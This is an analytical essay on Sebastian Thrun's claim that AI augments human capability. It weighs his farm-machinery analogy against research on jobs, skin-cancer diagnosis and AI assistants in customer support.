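# Sebastian Thrun's view of AI as a tool that augments human capability

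## Thrun's case: machines strengthened muscle, and AI will strengthen the mind

Sebastian Thrun, born in Solingen, Germany, in 1967, is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who started Google's self-driving car project. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will multiply the work human minds can do, as engines and other earlier machines did for muscles, and that people who use it will become "superhuman". He has made the case mostly in talks, interviews and short articles for general audiences. He uses the same few images in nearly all of them, and together they form a fairly definite argument, though some of its parts are only loosely connected.

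### Career and commercial interests

Thrun became widely known on October 8, 2005, when his team from Stanford University won a race for driverless cars through the Nevada desert. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had set the race as a "Grand Challenge". Heuer (2021), in *Sebastian Thrun and his positive faith in technology*, describes the win as the moment when robot cars suddenly seemed within reach. Thrun also had a personal reason for the work, because a friend from high school had died in a traffic accident.

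A later exchange with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, partly explains Thrun's optimism. On a 2017 panel, transcribed in Sinovation Ventures' *The Future of AI*, Thrun recalled that Page asked him for a car that could drive itself on any street in California. Thrun replied that he was the world expert and that it could not be done. Page asked for the technical reason. Thrun went home and could not find one, and about fifteen months later his small team had a car that had driven a thousand miles of difficult Californian roads. Since then, he has distrusted experts who call things impossible, including himself.

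The project later became Waymo, the robotaxi company. Thrun went on to co-found Udacity, which sells online courses, and Cresta, whose software prompts call-center staff while they talk to customers. He also ran Kitty Hawk, an electric aircraft maker that wound down in 2022. At the end of a conference talk in August 2026, he revealed the name of a robotics start-up, Dulo, but almost nothing else about it. Citing the company's website, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup* that Dulo is developing "foundation models for hardware design", meaning large AI models that help to design machines.

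Thrun founds AI companies and sells their products, and Udacity sells retraining to people whose work is changing. This makes him an interested party when he predicts that AI will be good for those who adopt it, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Rules inferred from examples

Thrun's argument rests on one technical idea, machine learning. He discusses it on stage at TED with Chris Anderson, who runs the conference series, in *What AI is-and isn´t* (Thrun and Anderson, 2017). Thrun explained that programmers traditionally write software like a very long kitchen recipe: if the water is too hot, turn the temperature down; if it is too cold, turn it up. A modern phone runs on about 12 million lines of such instructions, and a mistake in any of them can crash it. In machine learning, the engineer instead gives the computer examples, and the computer infers its own rules. Thrun compared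 this to raising children, who work things out by stumbling, falling and getting up again, without their parents dictating a rule for every situation.

His own cars illustrate the change. At Google he had hired the best software engineers he could find to write driving rules. At Udacity, two engineers got a car to drive itself in three months, with help from students who competed to solve parts of the problem. The team drove one route from Mountain View to San Francisco twenty times and fed the recordings to a learning program. After a few hours of processing, the car could drive the 33 miles by itself, in the rain, past 133 traffic lights. Thrun granted that it was not quite as good as Google's car. It was also driving the same road it had learned from, so the result is better evidence of how fast a machine can learn a repeated task than of how well it handles a new one.

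Thrun had already written his doctoral thesis on the method in the 1990s, but he told the TED audience not to bother reading it, because computers then had about the power of a cockroach's brain. Greater computing power and more data have made the difference since. Google's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from more than a million games, more than any human player could study.

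Learning machines can also pool what they learn. Schmidt and Thrun (2016) emphasize this in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, a Fortune article Thrun wrote with the executive chairman of Google's parent company. A human driver learns from a mistake, but other drivers go on to make the same one. When a self-driving car makes an error, every car in the fleet learns from it, and new cars start with everything the older ones have learned.

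The need for examples matters most for the argument about work. A computer that learns from examples needs many similar ones, and people produce many similar examples only when they do the same thing over and over. This is why Thrun is interested in what he calls repetitive work, which he says includes much of law, medicine and office work as well as the factory line. In an interview with the writer Alexander Görlach, he described machine learning as a tool with which a computer can "acquire the skills of highly repetitive work from people" (Görlach, 2020, *Shaping a New Era*).

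### The argument in six steps

Most of the reasoning was already in the Fortune article of June 2016. With what Thrun added over the next few years, it runs like this:

1. Machines multiplied human physical strength.
2. One farmer could then feed many people, and most people left the fields.
3. They took up occupations that nobody had thought of before.
4. Today most people work in offices, where the work is as repetitive as farming was.
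5. AI can learn the repetitive part of that work and do it.
6. People will turn to creative work, as they did when they left the farm.

By the "agricultural revolution" Thrun means the mechanization of farming, not its invention, and he uses the steam engine to stand for all the machinery involved. At TED he imagined himself three hundred years ago as little Sebastian with a steam engine in his pocket, promising the villagers that it would make them a hundred times as strong, while Anderson stood in the stable and worried about who would milk his cow. Thrun made the comparison most compactly a month later, in PBS NewsHour's short television talk *Will artificial intelligence help us solve every problem?*, broadcast on May 25, 2017. He said that AI is to the brain what the steam engine was to muscle, and that one farmer can now make food for 150 people. His lists of the occupations that followed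 mechanization include software engineers, television anchors, investment bankers, airline pilots and dentists.

The comparison is inexact. A tractor lets one person work more land by replacing the farmer's muscles, rather than strengthening them. Thrun has been inconsistent on this point. At a Vanity Fair summit in San Francisco in 2016, he said that technology would now move from "replacing our muscles" to "making our brains stronger", according to TechRadar's *Former Google VP thinks AI will improve humanity*. At TED he insisted that farm equipment "never replaced us", since it could not farm by itself. Both statements can be true, because a machine may replace the muscle and still need the farmer. By the same reasoning, AI would replace some of the thinking and still need the thinker, but people disagree about whether it will continue to need one.

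Thrun's argument depends heavily on his claim about office work, which has the least support. His usual figure is 75 percent. At TED he said that 75 percent of people work in offices "and do repetitive things"; at the Vanity Fair summit he said that 75 percent do "mindless work". The number of office workers does not show how much of their work is repetitive, and Thrun relies on examples to make that case. He says that accountants do the same spreadsheet sums all their lives, and that dermatologists and lawyers also do repetitive work. He estimated that 90 percent of his own job as a chief executive was repetitive, including four hours of email a day. On the 2017 panel he called some of these jobs degrading and compared them with the life of European peasants in an age of endless war. The moderator, the journalist John Markoff, replied that he would rather be an accountant, and Thrun conceded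 the point.

*Augmentation* means using a machine to help a person do more or better work while the person stays part of the task, whereas *automation* means using a machine to do the task in the person's place. Thrun prefers to talk of augmentation. He usually describes an AI that looks over a worker's shoulder, learns the routine and makes the worker 10 or 50 times as effective at it. But on the panel he said that anything repetitive in an office can be automated, and at TED he described his group's software for recognizing skin cancer as "augmenting, or competing" with dermatologists, depending on one's point of view.

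Thrun's best-known invention, the self-driving car, shows why augmentation is hard to separate from automation, since the same machine can do either depending on whose task one has in mind. The car automates driving, but Thrun told PBS that he would love to put his nine-year-old son in one and let him travel alone to school and to his friends. For the boy, the car is an augmentation because it would let him go where he could not go before.

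Others favored augmentation long before Thrun. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 of a symbiosis between people and computers, and in 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a program for augmenting the human intellect. Markoff mentioned Engelbart on the panel and observed that IBM and Microsoft now presented themselves as companies for "intelligence augmentation". Kai-Fu Lee, an investor, joked that he would say the same if he had shareholders to answer to. Thrun went further, arguing in Sinovation Ventures' transcript that the entire history of technology is intelligence augmentation. But if that is true of every machine ever built, it doesn't help us predict which uses of AI will keep people in work and which will not.

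Thrun believes that everyone is "insanely creative", hotel maids as much as the TED audience, and that people mostly lack the time and means to act on their ideas. With AI, he suggests, someone might think up a new product over a beer and have it running the next morning. He told the panel that machines had given people free time once before, which they used to learn to read and write, and that everybody is now an author on Facebook and Twitter. He also expects food, medicine, education, housing and transport to become cheaper for everyone.

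Anderson raised an objection from Martin Ford, a writer on automation, that this time computers will take over new occupations as fast as people invent them. Thrun replied that, as an AI researcher, he had seen machines make no real progress on creativity or "out-of-the-box thinking". He said all the progress had been in repetitive work, such as document searches, contract drafting and the screening of X-rays. The final step of his argument therefore requires both that humans are creative and that machines are not, or at least lag well behind. His evidence about machines was an observation of the systems of 2017.

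### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Thrun calls people superhuman when a machine lets them do what no one could do unaided. He applies the word to reach, memory and expertise, and moves between them without noting the shift.

Machines have most clearly extended people's reach. Thrun told the TED audience that we can "swim" across the Atlantic in 11 hours, and take a device out of a pocket and shout all the way to Australia. In this sense people clearly became superhuman long ago, but that implies little about the people themselves, since flying across the Atlantic doesn't make a passenger a better swimmer.

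Thrun also expects AI to improve memory. Schmidt and Thrun imagined devices that help us recognize everyone we have ever met, recall anything we have ever said and in effect speak every language. At TED, Thrun added that children would no longer need spelling classes, and in an interview with the insurance company Swiss Life around 2020, he promised that AI would give people "a perfect memory". He would go as far as a brain implant that supplies whatever information its owner wants. At the end of his conversation with Anderson, Thrun admitted that the implant is a bit scary but assured the audience that they would love it once they had it.

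Expertise is the boldest of the three. In April 2017 Thrun said that we would probably have an IQ of 1,000 or more, and on television in May he raised the figure to 10,000. These numbers are hard to take literally, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, with the average at 100 and, on the usual scale, a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average. If everyone had the same AI, everyone's performance would rise together and the average IQ would still be 100. Thrun seems to mean an absolute gain, in which an ordinary person can solve problems that now take a specialist.

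He had tried something similar at Udacity, whose sales staff answered questions from prospective students by online chat. Cresta's *The Shape of Work to Come* describes how Thrun and one of his students collected the transcripts and noted which chats had ended with a student signing up. A machine-learning system picked out the most effective answers to common questions. When a similar question arrived, the program suggested an answer, which the salesperson could adapt before replying. The team could then handle twice as many prospects at once and signed up a larger share of them. Thrun said the system had packaged the skills of the best salespeople and passed them on to everybody else. The account mentions no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the software, but the mechanism is clear enough. It differs from the airplane's because the expertise comes from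 other people through the machine.

Another example in the Fortune article fits none of these uses very well. The article says that Lee Sedol understood Go more deeply and greatly improved his play after his games against AlphaGo, and that we could all be like him. In this example the person keeps the gain when the machine is off, whereas most of Thrun's superhumans would lose their powers.

### What changed between 2016 and 2026

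Thrun's farming comparison has hardly changed in ten years. It appears in the Fortune article, at TED, on television and in the interview with Görlach, where he called the 2020s the decade of AI and expected office workers to hand some of their work to machines as farm laborers once had. He used it again with Heuer in 2021. Futurism's *AI Will Give Rise to “Superhuman Workers,” Says Google X Co-Founder* reports that at the World Government Summit in Dubai, around 2018, he spoke of moving from a repetitive society to a creative one in which AI makes a doctor or lawyer "a superhuman". But in an early essay, *The Future of Work*, he drew a much darker conclusion about jobs from the same tractor and the same 75 percent figure.

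Thrun still compared AI to machinery in an interview of February 2026. When Heuer (2026) asked him in *Sebastian Thrun on the next wave of AI* how people and AI should divide the work, he answered that AI is best seen as "an enhancement", just as agricultural machinery enhances people and does not really replace them. But his numbers were smaller and easier to check. Instead of workers 50 or 100 times as effective, he spoke of people who create content becoming at least five times as efficient, and judged software engineers already twice as good as in 2023. He did not use the word "superhuman" or mention four-digit IQs in this interview.

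AI systems had become far more general. In 2017 Thrun stressed that every success in AI was extremely specialized and that AlphaGo could not even play chess. By 2026 he was talking about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had unexpectedly turned out to be able to write software and speak Italian. He foresaw companies having their own AI with information about their history, staff and documents. Because anyone can now program in plain English, he expected many more people to take up software engineering, and he advised them to be generalists and to experiment. He thought a manager with good AI support might oversee 30 or 40 people, compared with the tech industry's norm of seven, and companies would need fewer layers of management.

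This is still augmentation for the manager who remains. It is harder to see who is augmented in another of Thrun's predictions, that in future "your AI will interview my AI" and get exactly the same result, without the journalist or Thrun taking part. In the same conversation in which he called AI an enhancement, he also predicted that machines would take over most human labor within about ten years, because most of it is repetitive.

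## Does the comparison with farm machinery hold for jobs?

In *Machines Pulling Ahead, Quickly*, a 2015 essay for a Pacific Standard magazine series on the future of work, Thrun predicted that AI would take away most office work. He wrote that a lawyer, accountant or secretary with a good AI system would soon be 100 times as effective, "which means we'll need fewer lawyers, accountants, and secretaries". He compared them to farmers who replaced 100 field hands with a tractor and plow. Many people would be left behind, he wrote, and "only a small group will command technology and command AI". He said he did not know what this would mean for everyone.

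By June 2016, Thrun was telling readers of Fortune to stop worrying. He still compared AI to farm machinery, but he now added that the people who left the fields went on to invent new occupations, a point missing from the essay. Whether the comparison is reassuring depends on those new occupations.

### Automated tasks and surviving jobs

The one cheerful idea in Thrun's essay is that, with such effective machines, we could all work one or two hours a day and keep today's standard of living. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a line-by-line response. Much of it is mockery, but it raises a good question about how a doctor or a plumber is supposed to get down to two hours.

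Thrun's figures produce roughly the number he gave. If the 75 percent of the workforce in offices becomes 100 times as fast and the other 25 percent works no faster, the country can produce what it does now in about 26 percent of the hours, or two hours of an eight-hour day. But that is an average. A plumber would still need eight hours to finish a day's work, while an accountant would need about five minutes. Everyone could have a two-hour day only if most office workers learned plumbing or a similar trade. The essay doesn't explain how that would happen, and Thrun observed that people were working more.

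Similarly, after Thrun's later Vanity Fair talk, TechRadar pointed out that he had not said where the workers freed from "mindless work" would go. He had said only that humanity came out better from every earlier shift of this kind.

In the February 2026 interview, Thrun said that machines will soon automate most human labor and that AI rarely replaces people directly. Both claims can be true because a job consists of many tasks. Thrun told Heuer that the days of doctors who spend their lives looking only at chest X-rays are over. If software reads the X-rays, such a doctor may spend the day with patients instead, keeping the job even though software now does most of the old tasks.

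This explains how a particular worker can keep a job, but not how many workers an employer will want. For example, Thrun forecasts that managers will have 30 or 40 people each. A company with 1,000 staff needs about 143 first-line managers if each has seven people, but about 29 if each has 35. AI would have enhanced the 29 who remain without taking over any manager's whole job, yet the company would have 114 fewer managers. Field hands lost their work in the same indirect way, because a farmer with a tractor needed fewer of them.

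Thrun answered in the interview that more effective people bring growth. If the company grew fivefold, it would need all 143 managers again. So the argument depends on how much demand rises when work becomes cheaper.

### What happened to farm workers, weavers and horses

Mechanization removed most farm jobs, though Thrun's remark that farm equipment "never replaced us" is correct as a description of the machine. About 41 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. The steam engine Thrun cites played a fairly small part, mainly in threshing. The gasoline tractor did much more, along with better seed and fertilizer.

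The historical record is the strongest evidence for Thrun's view. The farm workers' children and grandchildren found other work, and the country did not have permanent mass unemployment. Jobs and real wages have both grown in the industrial countries since the middle of the nineteenth century, with interruptions.

But the share of American workers in farming fell by only about 3 percent a year on average, slowly enough that much of the change could happen between generations, as children chose not to farm. If machines came to do half of all present work within ten years, the share left to people would fall by about 7 percent a year. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the first measures jobs and the second measures tasks, but in a change that fast, a person of 45 would have to adjust during their own career.

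Wages can also lag far behind output. In *Engels' Pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Most of the gain went to profits. Wages caught up later in the century, after many of the early factory workers had died. Gregory Clark and other historians have estimated faster wage growth, so the size of the lag is disputed. But two generations of workers could see little of the kind of long-run gain Thrun describes.

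Chris Anderson raised this transition problem at TED. He worried that millions of jobs, especially driving jobs, could suddenly disappear and leave the country "in revolution" before anyone saw the benefits. Thrun agreed that it was "a big issue". He then offered what he called an optimistic pitch, the story of little Sebastian and the steam engine, which covers the eventual benefits but not the transition.

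The economist Wassily Leontief made a more troubling comparison in the early 1980s. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he suggested that the same might happen to human workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew to more than 21 million by 1900, even as railways and the telegraph spread, because a growing economy needed them for work the new machines could not do. Demand for horses had risen for a century, but it fell once engines could do nearly all of that work too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

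The usual reply is that people can learn new work and horses can't. Martin Ford, whose view that this time is different Anderson had raised with Thrun, addressed this argument in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. Ford accepted that people had always stayed ahead of their machines because they could learn and adapt. But he argued that the coming machines are nothing like the tractors that displaced horses, because they also think, learn and adapt. A displaced accountant may therefore retrain for an occupation that a machine is learning at the same time.

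Thrun's reply was that machines had made no real progress on creativity. Even if that had stayed true, it would show only that some work is left for people, not that there is enough of it, that it pays well, or that the people who lose repetitive jobs will get it. People have advantages that horses lack, since they can vote and own shares in the machines, and they prefer to buy some services from other people. These advantages could help people share in the gains, but in a quite different way from the invention of new occupations.

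### When higher productivity adds jobs

The *price elasticity of demand* measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. The elasticity is 2 if a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by 2 percent, and 0.5 if it raises the quantity by half a percent. Bread has a low elasticity, because people who can already afford enough of it won't eat much more when it gets cheaper.

Suppose that AI multiplies the output of each worker by k, and that prices fall in proportion, to 1/k of what they were. With an elasticity of e, buyers then want k^e times as much. Each worker makes k times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by the factor

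k^e / k = k^(e−1).

The table gives this factor for three of Thrun's estimates: the doubling he sees among software engineers, the fivefold gain he expects for people who create content, and the hundredfold gain from his 2015 essay. A value of 1 means employment stays the same.

| Elasticity of demand | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
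| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 2.51 |

The field hands in Thrun's essay are in the top row, where one person does the work of 100 and nobody buys more than before. His later optimism is justified only if the elasticity is at least 1 or new jobs appear in another industry. When he told Heuer that the world has "an infinite thirst for software engineers", he was in effect claiming a high elasticity for software. That is plausible, since there is a lot of software that nobody has yet found worth paying for. A high elasticity is less plausible for tax returns, because most people need one a year whatever the price.

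The formula assumes that elasticity stays constant as the price falls, that incomes don't change, and that competition passes all the savings on to customers. It also treats labor as the only cost. If other costs don't fall, a large gain in productivity can eliminate most of an occupation's jobs even where buyers respond strongly to price. For example, if labor is half the cost of a product, a hundredfold gain in output per worker lowers the price by only about half. With an elasticity of 1.2, sales then rise to about 2.3 times their original level, and employment falls by almost 98 percent instead of growing to 2.5 times its original level.

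Automation and employment have sometimes grown together. In *Automation and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2019) studied the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. In each, employment rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, then fell while productivity kept growing. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers increased. Bessen attributes this pattern to changes in elasticity. Cloth was at first so expensive that many people owned very few clothes, and they bought much more as it became cheaper. Once they had full wardrobes, they bought little extra cloth when prices fell further, so each improvement in the looms reduced employment. Population and incomes were also growing, so lower prices do not account for all of the increase in cloth purchases.

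Demand for food already had little room left to grow when the tractor arrived, because people can eat only so much. This makes farming, Thrun's favorite example, an odd choice for reassuring office workers about their jobs. Textiles before 1900 would have been a better one. Farming does support his claim that new occupations appear elsewhere, but that is little evidence about whether accountants will keep working as accountants.

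### The driverless car and the bargaining power of workers

The formula also depends on every unit of output still needing some human work. When cars drive themselves, a ride needs no driver, so even if rides become cheap and people take ten times as many, drivers get no extra work. There will be more jobs in cleaning, repair and remote assistance, but these are different jobs, perhaps in different places.

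A self-driving car augments a passenger who can't drive, such as Thrun's son or a blind person. But it also does the work of a paid driver. According to Heuer, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025, giving passengers rides for which no driver earned a fare. So when Thrun says that AI enhances people, the people who benefit may not be the ones who used to do the work.

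Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, agrees with Thrun that machines that extend human abilities can create more value than machines that imitate them. But in *The Turing Trap* (2022) he argues that nothing guarantees we will get the first kind. Workers can bargain for a share of the gain as long as they are still needed, but if machines replace them, that power passes to the owners of the technology. Brynjolfsson thinks incentives favor replacement too much because engineers aim to match human performance, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one, and the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. He calls this a trap because people without economic power also lose the political power to change it.

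The argument explains how Thrun's "small group" who command AI could arise. But it depends on substitution being widespread, which researchers can try to measure.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Several research teams have looked for effects on jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The most discussed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers through June 2026, to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few.

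They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. In absolute terms, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

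The study also separates automation from augmentation, so it tests Thrun's view fairly directly. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This evidence suggests Thrun is right that AI can augment workers without reducing employment, but that does not happen in every occupation that adopts it.

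Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, do not call this proof that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and control for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

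A second warning sign comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment and found about 1.5 million fewer jobs than that trend predicted, a shortfall of between 4 and 5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the missing workers are people who were never hired. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports their caution, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganized their work around it.

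Other researchers find little or no effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. According to a summary of the paper, 98 percent of users thought chatbots had not changed their earnings.

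The work itself had changed. Some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, and 85 percent put the time they saved into other parts of their jobs. This is close to what Thrun meant by enhancement, but without the growth in pay. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings rise faster, but they were too few to affect the average.

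Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms adopting chatbots were not responsible for the decline. This is the best evidence against reading the American gap as an effect of AI. But the records end in December 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves were common in offices. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss an effect on both, for instance if customers use a chatbot instead of hiring any accountant.

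The evidence conflicts even on the narrower point about firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the research and calls it mixed. It cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, again mainly through slower hiring. They inferred adoption from the skills firms asked for in job advertisements, whereas the Danish team asked the workers.

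In the most recent study to report a null result, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to test whether unemployment among new graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. It did not jump relative to earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made no significant difference.

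This need not contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't find a first job in accounting may take one in a shop or a hospital, and will then be employed, but outside the exposed occupations. On Thrun's view that would be an early stage of the move into other work. Unemployment figures don't record which job the graduate took, so they can't show whether the move was a good one.

The revised payroll study offers one explanation of why young workers are affected first. Their employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books. Employment of experienced workers has risen in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from mentors. If this is right, AI is replacing the knowledge beginners bring to a job, but not what veterans have learned at work. Veterans learned it by starting as beginners,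 however, and the Burning Glass researchers warn that young people could lose that chance.

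## Do people who use AI become more capable?

Thrun expects AI to help most the beginners who are missing from the payroll records. If a machine can supply what veterans know, a newcomer shouldn't need a long apprenticeship. But people may do better work only while they use the machine, or they may learn skills they keep without it. A pocket calculator helps nearly everyone do arithmetic but makes hardly anyone better at doing it unaided. Thrun's two main examples, a program that recognizes skin cancer and another that coaches salespeople, mostly concern how well people work while using AI.

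### Skin cancer: a contest between doctors and a program

Thrun was the senior author of the skin cancer study he described at TED. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) started with a neural network already trained to sort 1.28 million ordinary photographs. They retrained it on about 127,000 images of skin conditions and set aside 1,942 others, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, for testing.

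Dermatologists then judged 376 of the test images in three tests. One test mixed common skin cancers with harmless growths. The other two mixed melanomas, the deadliest skin cancer, with ordinary moles. One of these used plain photographs, and the other used pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. For each image the doctors said whether they would biopsy or treat the patient, or reassure them.

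The researchers scored the dermatologists and the program on *sensitivity*, the share of cancers caught, and *specificity*, the share of harmless growths correctly left alone. The program estimates the probability that each image shows cancer, and its users choose how high that probability must be for the program to flag the image. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Most of the dermatologists did worse than the program at a comparable setting.

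Thrun told the TED audience that 25 dermatologists had taken part. That many took the first test, but 22 and 21 took the two melanoma tests, and the paper's summary gives the number as 21. He made a larger error in a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sebastian Thrun*, when he said that all 129,000 images had been biopsied. Dermatologists had labeled many of the training images by eye. This error doesn't affect the comparison with doctors, which used only biopsied cases.

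*Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019) made the more serious complaint that nobody could reproduce the result because the team had not released its data. But other groups have since obtained similar results with their own systems. In one test listed in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a program caught 80.5 percent of cancers and 95 human participants caught 77.6 percent, with nearly equal specificity.

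None of this shows that the program makes a doctor better, because Esteva's team never had doctors work with it. Thrun described it as "augmenting, or competing" with dermatologists, but the experiment tested only how well it competed.

Thrun's evidence for augmentation was a single story. A well-known dermatologist collaborating on the project looked at a patient's mole and judged it harmless. The app on his phone then classified it as melanoma. He was puzzled but sent the mole for biopsy, which showed an aggressive melanoma. The case shows how a second opinion can help, but people tell stories like this only when the machine turns out to be right.

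Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues later tested doctors and programs together in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They asked 302 people from 41 countries, from beginners to specialists, to diagnose images with and without a program's estimates. With the estimates, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, and the least experienced gained most. But when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong estimates, people at every level, including experts, did worse.

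Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) pooled ten such studies in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. With AI, clinicians' average sensitivity rose from 74.8 to 81.1 percent and their specificity from 81.5 to 86.1 percent. Medical students and general practitioners again improved much more than dermatologists. This research supports Thrun's view better than his own study does, although most of it used stored images rather than patients in a clinic.

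Thrun told PBS that a smartphone could bring the skill of a Stanford doctor to the entire world. Even an imperfect program could greatly help someone who will never see a dermatologist. But cancer was far more common in the test images than on a typical person's skin. In the test with plain photographs, 33 of the 130 images, or about a quarter, showed melanoma.

If a quarter of 1,000 moles are melanomas, a program that catches 90 percent of melanomas and correctly clears 80 percent of harmless moles would raise 225 correct alarms and 150 false ones. If only one in a hundred is a melanoma, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 96 percent of its alarms would be false. Someone would still have to examine everyone it flagged. Concerns like this made Thrun cautious about releasing the app. He told the audience at his conversation with Anderson that it needed more testing,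 and that he would feel very bad if people skipped the doctor and the program was wrong.

### Experts on their first day

In his other example, Thrun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that becoming an expert at a job takes something like 10,000 hours, which is about five years of full-time work. He said that a machine can watch experts, extract their rules and give those rules to newcomers, and so "make people expert on the very first day of their work". He mentioned law, sales, driving and cancer diagnosis as fields where this could happen. He also thought that a machine could pick up skills that experts can't put into words.

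Cresta turned the idea into a product, using the method Thrun had tried with Udacity's sales staff. In an example from Vanian's (2020) *Founder of Google’s Moonshot Factory and Udacity makes a big new bet*, a customer calls a home improvement store about a kitchen sink, and the agent may see a prompt to ask about tiles. Zayd Enam, Cresta's chief executive and Thrun's former doctoral student, had first wanted to automate answers to email, but Thrun advised him to pick something narrower that made money.

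The best evidence on instant experts comes from customer support, a similar job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't yet.

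The assistant had learned from past chats labeled with their outcomes and whether the agent was one of the company's top performers. It suggested replies and relevant technical documents. This was augmentation in the strict sense, because agents could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and customers saw only what the agents sent.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. Agents who had the assistant and two months on the job did as well as agents with more than six months who had no assistant. The assistant therefore saved beginners at least four months, which is a lot in an industry where many people leave within a year, though it did not make them experts on their first day. People learn this job in months, so the result doesn't show whether AI could save a surgeon or trial lawyer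 a similar share of their 10,000 hours.

The best agents gained little from the assistant. They worked slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. This would make sense if the assistant mainly passes on what top performers already do. The economists found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Some of what the assistant passed on was tacit knowledge, such as when to ask another question before offering a diagnosis. That complicates the suggestion from the payroll data that tacit knowledge protects experienced workers. An employer that can copy some of that knowledge has less reason to pay extra for it, although the economists had no data on wages.

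Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name the company that made the assistant, but good circumstantial evidence suggests it was Cresta. They thank both Enam and Thrun for comments. They describe the software company as a Fortune 500 business that serves small and medium-sized firms, which fits Intuit. According to Cresta, Enam took an internship at Intuit to try out his product there, and Intuit became a customer five months later. If it was Cresta, Thrun had a financial interest in the product behind the strongest evidence for his view. Outside economists did the analysis, and a leading journal published it in 2025.

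The 15 percent estimate is also much lower than Cresta's own numbers. The company's funding press release said that early versions had doubled the throughput of sales teams and raised their effectiveness by 54 percent. SalesTechStar's *Interview with Zayd Enam, Co-Founder and CEO of Cresta* describes the product as "effectively turning every agent into an immediate expert". The figures could all be right, since selling and technical support are different jobs, but only the 15 percent estimate has a published comparison group.

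*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment in which an AI assistant in Alibaba's customer service improved conversations with customers but did not resolve their underlying problems any better. The assistant also disrupted the work of the top agents.

### What became of Kasparov's chess teams

At TED, Thrun endorsed a broader claim by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, that a good way of working with a computer matters more than the strength of either the person or the machine. Kasparov had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and afterwards promoted a form of chess in which people play with computers' help. He based his claim on a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who had machines of their own. After Anderson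 recounted the story on stage, Thrun said that Kasparov was "exactly correct" and that the combination of human and machine intelligence makes us stronger.

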